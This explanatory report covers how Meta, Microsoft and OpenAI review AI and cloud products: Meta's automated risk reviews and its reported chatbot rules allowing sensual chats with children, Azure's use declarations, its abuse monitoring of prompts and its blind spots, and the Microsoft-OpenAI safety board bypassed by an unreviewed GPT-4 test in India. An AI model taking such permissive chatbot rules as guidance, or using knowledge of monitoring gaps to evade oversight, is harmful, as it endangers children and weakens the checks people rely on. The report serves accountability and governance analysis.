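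If Meta automated the full 90%, software would handle 1,620 of the 1,800 monthly reviews and people would handle 180. If the software wrongly treated 1% of its cases as low-risk, a hypothetical rate, about 16 projects that needed an expert would go ahead without one each month, or nearly 200 a year.

Meta says it audits the automated decisions on projects that people do not assess, which is the right kind of check, but it has not said how many it audits or what it finds. Suppose it audited a random 5% of the 1,620 cases each month, or 81 cases. Even if the auditors recognised every mistake they examined, there would be a 44% chance (0.99^81) that they found none of the month's 16 mistakes. Over a year they would find about ten, enough to reveal a problem, but long after most of those products had launched.

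### What a questionnaire misses

A team can answer every question honestly and still leave out the main risk. Suppose the location feature also shows when two friends were last in the same place. The team correctly answers on the form that the feature collects no new data, because Instagram already has the locations. A reviewer who has worked with victims of domestic abuse might realise that a violent partner could use the feature to find out whom someone had been meeting. The team never thought of this, so it has no reason to mention it or ask for a human review.

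Meta's second route to human review might catch the problem if the software looks beyond the team's answers. A language model given the full design and told to look for misuse could well identify the risk from the violent partner. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, argued in September 2025 that AI cannot accurately assess risks that arise from how people and technology interact. That seems too sweeping. Human reviewers also miss such risks, and settling the question would require a comparison of human and AI reviews of the same projects, which Meta has not published.

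A team can also describe its own product incorrectly. Meta promised that children using Messenger Kids, its messaging app for under-13s, could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. The FTC alleges that between December 2017 and July 2019, coding errors let children join group chats and video calls with unapproved people. If a questionnaire had asked whether the app limited children to approved contacts, the team would presumably have said yes.

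A human reviewer reading the same description might have believed it too. The best way to find this fault is to test the app or examine its code, and automation could improve this step. Meta says it now uses AI to detect code that may break its requirements and continuously checks the standard technical solutions teams use to meet them. It has also built "policy zones" into its systems to restrict data to allowed purposes.

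These tools reduce how much Meta has to rely on what a team declares. If a team declares that it will use phone numbers only for account security, a policy zone could stop the advertising system from reading them. The tools can't establish whether a feature is suitable for a 13-year-old, so the team's own judgement still matters a great deal for questions like that.

### The chatbot rules that people approved

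Human review at Meta has also failed. In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

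The rules also allowed chatbots to describe a child as attractive, and listed as acceptable a reply praising the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people and, with a disclaimer, to write a false story about a living person's health.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. It is unclear from Reuters' account whether every approver read the passages about children. They either accepted a standard that Meta later disowned or approved rules they hadn't properly checked, so the review failed even though several departments took part.

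Commercial pressure may be part of the explanation. Common Dreams quotes another Reuters report, in which two people said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. If the account is right, a reviewer who objected to the rules would have been opposing the chief executive's known wishes.

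Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Stone also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out, and the company declined to provide the revised document. Senator Markey's office stressed in a letter to Meta that the company had used the rules internally and changed them only because of the press report.

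*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* covers the rules Meta later added for teenagers' use of its chatbots. In April 2026, Meta began letting parents in five countries see the broad topics their children had discussed with its AI over the previous seven days, according to The Independent's *Parents can now see what kids are asking Meta AI* (2026). Parents might not be able to tell from a list of topics whether the AI had given the kind of reply the old rules allowed.

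This episode weakens the argument that Meta would be safe if it just kept its human reviewers. It also exposes a risk in the automated system, which depends on standards that people have written. When a new product falls outside the existing requirements, Meta sends the critical decisions to senior experts and turns their decisions into requirements for later products. A good decision then protects people in many products, but if the experts approve something like the chatbot rules, software could repeat the mistake across the company and record each product as compliant. Meta would need someone to review the requirements themselves, preferably someone who had not written them.

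### Staff cuts and wider automation

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation on 23 October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) gives no number, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* gives the reported total as more than 100. Those affected included product risk programme managers, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

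In a memo that Business Insider obtained, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process and no longer needed as many roles. This seems at odds with what Meta told IAPP after the NPR report, that its plans had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. The cuts did not necessarily make the remaining reviews worse. If software had taken over routine work, the remaining experts could have had as much time for difficult cases as before. It is hard to tell without knowing how many reviewers are left or how many cases each one handles.

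By March 2026 Meta was using AI throughout the process. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the AI fills in key documents in advance, identifies the relevant requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems before testing begins. In most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases. Meta aims to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default".

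Filling in the documents automatically could fix one weakness of the 2025 questionnaire, since software that reads the code might detect that a feature uses location data even if the team forgot to mention it. But it also changes what the declaration means, because a team that no longer has to describe its product may accept the completed form without thinking about the answers. The form would still count as the team's statement.

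It is also unclear whether Protti means that experts check every case, which would be a big change from the 2025 plan, or only a sample. Meta reports "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates and does not say how often experts overrule the AI or stop a launch. As with Microsoft, we can't judge how strict the reviews are from their number.

### Courts and regulators in 2026

No court or regulator appears to have published findings on the automated reviews, but several acted against Meta in 2026 over related matters. As a result, outsiders will see more of how the company works.

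*Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case brought by nearly every US state and territory. The states accused it of hiding findings that Facebook and Instagram are addictive. Their case relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which EPIC says show that the company understood the risks its designs posed to minors. If so, a better questionnaire would not have helped, because the company already had the information and released the features anyway. Meta admitted nothing in the settlement, which Protti signed as one of its two representatives, according to PPC Land.

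The settlement limits teenagers' time on the apps and creates an independent auditor. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor can examine relevant systems and records and speak to staff, except where legal privilege applies. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general and publishes summaries. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years. The audits could produce the first public outside evidence on whether Meta's teams meet the requirements they say they have met, at least for the protections in the settlement.

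In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Most of what we know about Meta's reviews comes from the company itself, and the ruling is a good reason to be cautious about its account.

Meta has also been moving the review of individual posts and advertisements to language models, as MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes. AFP's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026) reports that on 3 December the EU accused the company of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The accusation doesn't concern product launches or establish that automation caused the alleged failure.

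Separately, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the government was pressing Meta to submit its AI for federal review before release, and that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to do so.

The most direct challenge to Meta's system is the FTC's effort since 2023 to tighten its order against the company. The FTC is seeking the changes partly because, it alleges, an evaluator found "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme, according to MediaPost's *Meta Asks Appeals Court To Intervene In FTC Fight Over Teens' Data*. One proposed change would bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps, according to FindKnowDo's *FTC Proposes Placing Tougher Restrictions on Facebook Collection of Data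 on Minors*.

The assessor would judge the programme as a whole and would not have to examine each of the 1,800 monthly cases. But one serious gap could hold up every launch, including harmless ones. That would give Meta a strong reason to find faults in its automated reviews early. It would also put the assessor under great pressure to call a gap immaterial.

Meta has fought the proposal in court, arguing that only a judge can change the 2020 settlement. A federal judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the dispute, but an appeals court overturned him and sent the case back. In April 2026 the government asked the judge to reject Meta's renewed request to stop the FTC, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The two sides were still arguing in November, when Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over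 the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

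## Azure customers declaring what they will use AI for

When a company rents out AI over the internet, its customers usually build the final product, so it has to learn from them what the product is for. Microsoft does this on Azure through a policy called Limited Access. Customers who want certain services must register, and Microsoft decides whether they are eligible. For many of these services, customers must also declare a permitted use on the registration form and keep to it.

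Microsoft applied the policy to facial recognition in 2022 and also to OpenAI's models, but in the summer of 2024 it stopped requiring most customers of those models to declare their uses. A year later, the press reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure. That case raised the broader question of whether Microsoft could notice a forbidden use at all.

### Facial recognition

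On 21 June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using facial recognition on Azure. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval or lose access. The rule covers features that work out who a person is, including verification, which checks whether two faces match, such as a traveller's face and her passport photo, and identification, which looks for one face among many. Customers who only want to detect whether a picture contains a face, or whether the face is blurred, don't need approval. The grace period spared customers with working products a sudden cut-off, but during that year Microsoft kept serving uses it had not yet reviewed.

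Microsoft limits the Face service to customers who work directly with one of its account teams. An applicant picks a use from a list on the form, and Microsoft approves or refuses at its "sole discretion". A customer whose use is not on the list can only suggest that Microsoft add it. Applicants normally hear back within five to ten business days, according to Microsoft's FAQ. Approval covers only the chosen use, and Microsoft may later ask customers to confirm their information again, but it does not commit to a timetable.

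A fixed list is harder to evade than an open question, because a customer can't give a vague answer such as "improving security". But it also shows a dishonest applicant which answers are acceptable. The account-team requirement may help, since someone at Microsoft should know the customer's business, though that person probably also wants to make the sale.

US police departments cannot apply. Since June 2020 Microsoft has prohibited any use of the service "by or for" them, including by a contractor running the software on a department's behalf. The wording does not mention police forces in other countries. A ban on a type of customer is easier to enforce than a ban on a purpose, because Microsoft can usually find out who a customer is.

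In the June 2022 announcement, Microsoft also withdrew features that claimed to infer a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair or make-up. Microsoft said that there is no consensus on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling does not hold across situations, regions and groups of people. It also said that customers could misuse such features, for instance to deny people services unfairly. Microsoft kept the features for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities.

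Withdrawing a feature does not depend on customers being honest about how they will use it. An employer who wants to score job applicants on how cheerful they look can't get the tool from Azure by misstating that purpose, but a researcher with a harmless purpose can't get it either. Microsoft could make an exception for Seeing AI because it controls the finished product and does not have to rely on a customer's declaration.

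### Declaring every use of a language model

Azure customers use OpenAI's models through a service called Azure OpenAI. In early 2023, CIO Dive quoted Microsoft as saying that developers had to apply and describe their intended use before getting access.

In mid-2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to "attest to any and all use cases" for which they would use the service. After they selected a model, a form listed the uses they could choose from. They could use the service only for the uses they had selected, and had to submit another form before adding a use. Microsoft vetted applicants at its sole discretion and accepted only businesses and partners.

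Under this rule, the hospital supplier would have registered to use the system for drafting consultation notes, and would have had to register again before using it to suggest treatments. Customers with a new use once had to reapply for the whole service, but Microsoft later introduced a shorter form for adding uses.

Even honest customers would find such a rule hard to follow when using language models. If the supplier's system also begins to summarise a patient's history, it is unclear whether that is a new use or part of drafting the note. Broad categories would allow customers to make almost any change without filling in the form again, while narrow ones would require them to do so every few weeks.

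By November 2024, Microsoft had stopped requiring Azure customers to register unless they wanted to modify the content filters or abuse monitoring. Under Microsoft's *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service*, any Azure customer could use the models for any purpose that complied with the general terms and the code of conduct. The supplier could now add treatment advice without telling Microsoft, as long as the terms allowed it.

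A thread on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* (2024), narrows down the date of the change. On 20 July a customer asked how to register, and the next day a Microsoft staff member gave a link to the form. On 24 September another customer quoted the new wording and asked whether it meant no form was needed. For a time after the change, Microsoft still had a help page instructing customers to attest to every new use.

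Microsoft gave no reason for the change. The new rules open with almost the same sentence about protecting the rights of individuals and society that the old rules used to justify restricting access, but they admit nearly everyone. Applications probably multiplied as more companies adopted language models, the filters may have improved, and a customer waiting two weeks for approval could go to a competitor. These are guesses, and how well the change was justified depends on the actual reason. Dropping the form would have made little difference if reviewers had found almost every application harmless, but if they could not keep up, Microsoft gave up a check that was still finding problems.

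Outsiders cannot tell how much of Microsoft's vetting concerns a customer's purpose and how much concerns identity. Refusal figures would help, but Microsoft's answers to common questions about Limited Access include none. They explain what happens after a refusal, but not how often Microsoft refuses applications or why. An undated form for US government customers, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, has the older rule that customers must register every use. It lists two possible reasons for denial, that the customer is ineligible or that they applied from a personal email address. Neither concerns the proposed use, though Microsoft may well refuse applications for that reason too.

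### Registration for particular models

In 2026 Microsoft requires customers to register if they want to use a model it has designated as Limited Access or get approval to modify certain safeguards. Any customer can adjust how sensitive the content filters are, but customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to modify abuse monitoring. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for that approval, and some advanced models may have stricter criteria.

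Microsoft's list of new releases shows which OpenAI models it has designated:

| Release | Model | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1, a reasoning model | Required |
| March 2025 | computer-use-preview, which operates a computer | Required, even for customers already approved for other models |
| April 2025 | GPT-image-1, an image generator | Required |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Required |
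| August 2025 | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-chat | Not required |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-codex, for programming | Required, but automatic for customers approved for GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-image-1.5, an image generator | Required |

Microsoft now decides when to require a form based mainly on what a model can do. A customer approved for GPT-5 automatically gets the programming model, even if the customer applied for a purpose unrelated to writing software. Microsoft made an exception for the model that operates a computer because it poses new risks by acting on websites and in other programs.

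This is a sensible way to prioritize, because a company with a powerful model can usually do more damage than a company with a weak one. But a small model that screens tenants for a landlord could do more harm than GPT-5 writing advertisements, and the landlord would not have to register. The general terms still apply to the landlord, but Microsoft no longer has a declaration to compare with the actual use.

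### What Microsoft can see of later use

Once a customer has started using its AI models, Microsoft runs software that looks for signs of repeated violations of its terms. If the software finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample, and authorised employees examine it where necessary. They can see only data that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern, and only with a manager's approval. Microsoft can suspend a customer who breaks the rules.

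This monitoring is much better at finding some abuses than others. A request for help with a phishing email is suspicious in itself, but a request to translate a phone call looks the same whether the caller is a client of the company making the request or a target of illegal surveillance. The difference is how the company got the recording and what it will do with the translation.

Customers with very confidential data can apply to modify abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it no longer stores their prompts for human review, although software may still check them as they pass through. Microsoft warns that detection of abuse "may be less accurate" for these customers. Registration therefore matters most for them, because Microsoft relies more on what they declared when it can check less of their use. If the software detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept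 human review again and may restrict access.

Ordinary cloud storage has no comparable system. *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that a Microsoft spokesperson, asked about an Israeli military app in December 2026, told the agency that the company does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons". That statement is too broad for the AI models, because Microsoft's software checks their prompts, but it fits the storage at the centre of the Israeli case.

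### The Israeli Ministry of Defense

In early 2025 several news organisations reported that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI in the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. In May Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

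*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises an investigation that the Guardian published on 6 August with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had reportedly used Azure since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not hold the calls of an entire population. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

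According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), people within Unit 8200 told the journalists that the authorities had used data from the calls to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. They had also reportedly used it to blackmail and detain people in the West Bank.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit within the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

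Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final account of the case, describes the ministry as a commercial customer bound by the same terms as everyone else. Microsoft never suggests that the ministry made a false declaration on a Limited Access form. Cloud storage is not a Limited Access service, so the ministry would not have had to declare what it meant to store.

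The case therefore does not show that customer attestation failed. Microsoft said in May that it had not built surveillance software for the ministry. If that is correct, the case also fell outside the company's Sensitive Use reviews of custom systems.

In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help, beyond the standard contract, to rescue hostages. It reviewed requests individually, approving some and denying others, but does not say how many it denied. This came closer to requiring approval before use than anything in the storage contract, because someone at Microsoft considered a stated purpose before agreeing.

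The September decision ended Microsoft's part in storing the data but may have had little effect on the surveillance. Berger notes that unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up the data before losing access and that its operations were undamaged. The officials had an interest in saying so, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites further Guardian reporting that the data seemed to have left the country where Microsoft held it, and that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. If a provider can only withdraw its service, a customer can continue elsewhere as long as it has warning and another provider will accept it.

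### What the investigators examined

Neither Microsoft nor Covington read any of the ministry's stored content. The second review relied on Microsoft's business records, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records could show that the ministry used a great deal of storage in the Netherlands, but probably not what every file contained.

The amount of data stored is weak evidence of what it was for. If all 11,500 terabytes were phone calls at the standard digital rate of 64 kilobits per second, they would last about 400 million hours. The same space could hold far fewer hours of drone video, or years of routine backups. The Decoder also reports that it was unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

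Smith thanked the Guardian because its report drew on sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This fairly describes the stored calls, but it does not fully explain why the first review found nothing. The second review did not examine the content either, yet it found supporting evidence in Microsoft's own records. Some of those records must have existed in the spring. The first investigators may never have looked at them, or may have seen nothing remarkable in them until the Guardian reported what the storage was for. Microsoft has not published enough about either review to tell.

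Another possibility is that people inside Microsoft knew more than its headquarters did. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure, which suggests that somebody discussed the unit's needs with it. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. It also reported that the subsidiary's head was stepping down after that investigation and that several managers in its governance division had left. Microsoft's final summary does not mention the departures.

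If employees knew about the use but did not pass it on, Microsoft could have learned of it without reading customer files. The remedy would then be better reporting within the company, which is much easier to arrange than access to an army's data.

### Microsoft's changes

Two of Microsoft's changes came before the final summary. In November 2025 Smith told employees about a new channel, Trusted Technology Review, where they could report concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys its technology, anonymously if they wished. He also promised a stronger review before the company signs contracts that need extra human rights checks. Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) reproduces his message.

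The final summary, which Microsoft published in June 2026, covers five areas. Besides the reporting channel and more guidance for employees, Microsoft is:

- changing its pre-contract review for work related to national security;
- reviewing how it oversees security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
- introducing periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how they apply when a project grows or circumstances change.

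The pre-contract review comes closest to requiring approval before use. It lets Microsoft ask a military customer what it plans to do, and refuse or set conditions, before the customer has moved any data. Microsoft does not say whether the customer will have to sign a statement of use or who can block a contract. The review could catch a project whose purpose is plain from the start, but it would be less effective when a customer rents storage for one purpose and later adds another.

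Periodic reviews could help with that second problem, depending on what Microsoft reviews. The summary refers to Microsoft's policies and their application "in light of new information", such as a change in the scope of the work, but someone would still have to supply that information. Microsoft has not said that it will inspect what customers do, and its position on privacy suggests that it won't.

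Security clearances matter because an employee who has one may know what a military customer is doing but be legally unable to tell a manager abroad. Microsoft doesn't give this as its reason, and it promises to keep obeying every country's clearance laws. But this restriction would explain why clearances appear in a list of lessons from this case. It would also limit the new reporting channel, since revealing a military secret is illegal even when done anonymously.

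### The critics

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups welcomed the September decision as a first step. They urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli authorities and to suspend any service that contributed to abuses. They argued that years of published reports about surveillance of Palestinians had given Microsoft ample reason to look harder before the Guardian's investigation. This argument seems right, if incomplete, because a provider can know that an intelligence agency in a conflict is a high-risk customer without reading its stored files.

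At Microsoft's December 2025 annual meeting, investors also proposed that the company report on how well it prevents and detects customers' misuse of its technology. According to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025), shareholders approved none of the six proposals they had put on the ballot. The misuse proposal still won more than 26% of the vote, a large share for a proposal of this kind, and its backers filed it again in 2026.

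Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) calls the five-page summary a rare example of transparency but "wholly inadequate", because it concerned one contract, did not explain the investigators' methods and offered vague steps that Microsoft had mostly announced already. The investors also complained that it included no remedy for the people affected and no account of discipline within the company. Their main objection was that Microsoft's own checks had missed the misuse that journalists found.

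Microsoft answers that it already assesses human rights risks across its business and regularly publishes the results. The summary describes this programme at length but contains no measure of how often the programme detects misuse, which is what the investors wanted to know. Microsoft could start by publishing how many cases it found itself and how many it learned about from the press.

The proposal for the 2026 meeting, which IPJC (2026) published, also covers US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Microsoft says it does "not believe" that ICE is using its cloud for mass surveillance, but some of its employees have filed internal ethics reports raising that concern. Microsoft may be right, but it also found no breach by the Israeli ministry in May 2025, then cut off some of the ministry's services four months later. Its belief about ICE is therefore not strong evidence unless it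 explains what it checked.

A separate group of legal organisations wants Microsoft to publish more of what it found. When Microsoft opened the second review, it promised to share the factual findings with the public. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) reports a letter dated 7 December 2026 in which these organisations treat that promise as unfulfilled. The June summary gave the main finding, but only in a few sentences.

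Berger instead worries about the power such decisions give a private company. He argues that courts and governments often defer to security agencies, so technology companies may be among the few checks on surveillance. But a company that can cut off an intelligence service could also do so wrongly, or for commercial reasons, and agencies that fear being cut off may stop using outside providers. He also asks where Microsoft would draw the line if it objects to the surveillance itself, since an analyst who writes up an intercepted call in Word is also using its technology for surveillance. Berger favours clear published policies, which would also make it easier to judge whether Microsoft treats different governments alike.

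### Privacy and the checking of actual use

Microsoft's commitment not to read customers' content protects other customers as well as armies. The hospital supplier could hardly store consultation notes on Azure if Microsoft's staff might open them whenever a newspaper made an allegation. A provider that inspected everything would also hold a vast amount of information about other people, which governments would try to obtain. The critics' case is therefore stronger if it requires Microsoft to use what it already knows than if it requires Microsoft to read what customers store.

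Microsoft already knows who the customer is, which services it buys, how much storage it uses and in which country, and what Microsoft's own engineers helped to set up. With a declaration, it could compare this information with what the customer said it would do. If a ministry declared that it would store personnel records, but then filled thousands of terabytes while buying translation services, Microsoft would not know what the files were, but it would have good reason to ask. Without a declaration, Microsoft might take the same usage for ordinary growth.

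Even if Microsoft could not immediately disprove a false answer, it could later end the contract for the false statement alone, without proving what the files contained. In the Israeli case, the general terms already gave Microsoft sufficient grounds, so a declaration would mainly have helped it notice the problem earlier. An intelligence agency might also refuse to describe its work, or describe it as "data storage for defence purposes", which would be true but too vague to be useful.

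Another option would be a contract that lets an independent inspector examine a customer's use when there is serious evidence of abuse. The inspector could report only whether the customer had broken the terms, so Microsoft's staff would never see the data. A hospital might accept that condition, but a military intelligence service almost certainly would not if another cloud company didn't require it, so the customers who most need checking would be the first to leave.

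Microsoft still depends heavily on outsiders. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's role in Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care, prayer or family visits. Anadolu reports that the groups relied on internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower, which Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. The groups allege that servers in the Netherlands handle security and authentication for the app, and that permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank with a selfie that includes their location. They also warned that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but said they had not proved that anyone was using the app that way.

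The Israeli unit that runs the app said it complies with national privacy rules. Microsoft said it would investigate and answer regulators' questions, including those the Irish authority had already sent about parts of the app on servers in Ireland.

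## The joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft also builds products on other companies' AI, above all OpenAI's. The two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review and approve OpenAI's most capable models before release. Much of what outsiders know about how the board worked comes from two controversies, one over a test of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in India, and the other over what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues about the board's approvals.

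### The rules as the companies described them

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", for example in a Microsoft product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through red teaming. The review also looked for capabilities nobody had yet noticed.

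OpenAI (2023) described the safety board's power more directly in its own statement for the summit, saying that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold. The board did not decide whether to train a model, so either company could have a dangerous one in its laboratory before the board considered it.

A joint board has the advantage that each company's plans are reviewed by people who don't work for the managers eager to launch. But neither company's description of the board includes its thresholds, its members, or what happens if the two sides disagree.

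OpenAI called GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, the "first eligible deployment". Microsoft said that the process had covered several advanced models, including GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the other models came later that year. If so, the safety board had existed for more than a year without an eligible case when Microsoft began its test in India, and staff probably had little practice using it.

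### The Bing test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, made the test public that June in a New York Times article by Roose (2024). He said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

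Microsoft has given three accounts of its tests in India:

- In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, based on "earlier models".
- In June 2024 its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The article as first published, which the NZ Herald carried, has only this denial.
- After publication, Shaw said that "more research" had shown that Bing ran "a small flight" including results from an early version of GPT-4. A flight is a trial of new software on some of a product's real users. Shaw added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

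Microsoft has admitted the central claim, that it showed an early GPT-4 to users in India without prior review. Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board then did nothing is reported but not documented. Later approval is compatible with that claim, since the board may have accepted what had already happened.

Shaw also said in his first response that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, unless the companies reorganised the board in between.

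The false denial affected how people judged Kokotajlo. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft had denied his only specific complaint in the article. Shaw may well have made an honest mistake. But if so, Microsoft could not readily tell from its own records which model it had shown to the public, which is a serious weakness in a company that has to enforce a release gate.

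We don't know whether the early GPT-4 harmed anyone. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing's chatbot, which told a journalist it loved him around its public launch, seemed to have misbehaved with users in India months earlier. But Microsoft was also testing older models in India, so GPT-4 may not have produced the replies those users saw.

OpenAI's directors, who oversaw the company and were separate from the safety board, also had a complaint about how one of them learned of the test. According to Windows Central, the Wall Street Journal reported that an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Madhyamam Online, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, names the director as Tasha McCauley and says that Altman did not mention the test at the meeting. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine the incident had been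 "kind of completely ignored".

The same summary says that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Perhaps lower-level staff gave the advice, or OpenAI advised against the plan and did not learn that Microsoft had gone ahead. Whether Altman knew matters for judging him, because he could not have told the directors about a test he did not know was happening.

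### What OpenAI's directors heard about GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

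The New Yorker's account adds how Toner found out. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Ronan Farrow, one of the magazine's reporters, as saying that she asked for documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. The two accounts are consistent, but both may rely on the same few people. The claim therefore rests on reporting, and only the safety board's own record would settle it.

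Altman may have made an innocent mistake, either because someone told him that all three enhancements had passed or because he took a favourable discussion for a decision. Toner sees it as part of a pattern. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. If so, they were poorly placed to notice an error about three features.

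The directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with them. He returned within days. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the warning signs that led to the firing.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

More evidence emerged in 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No".

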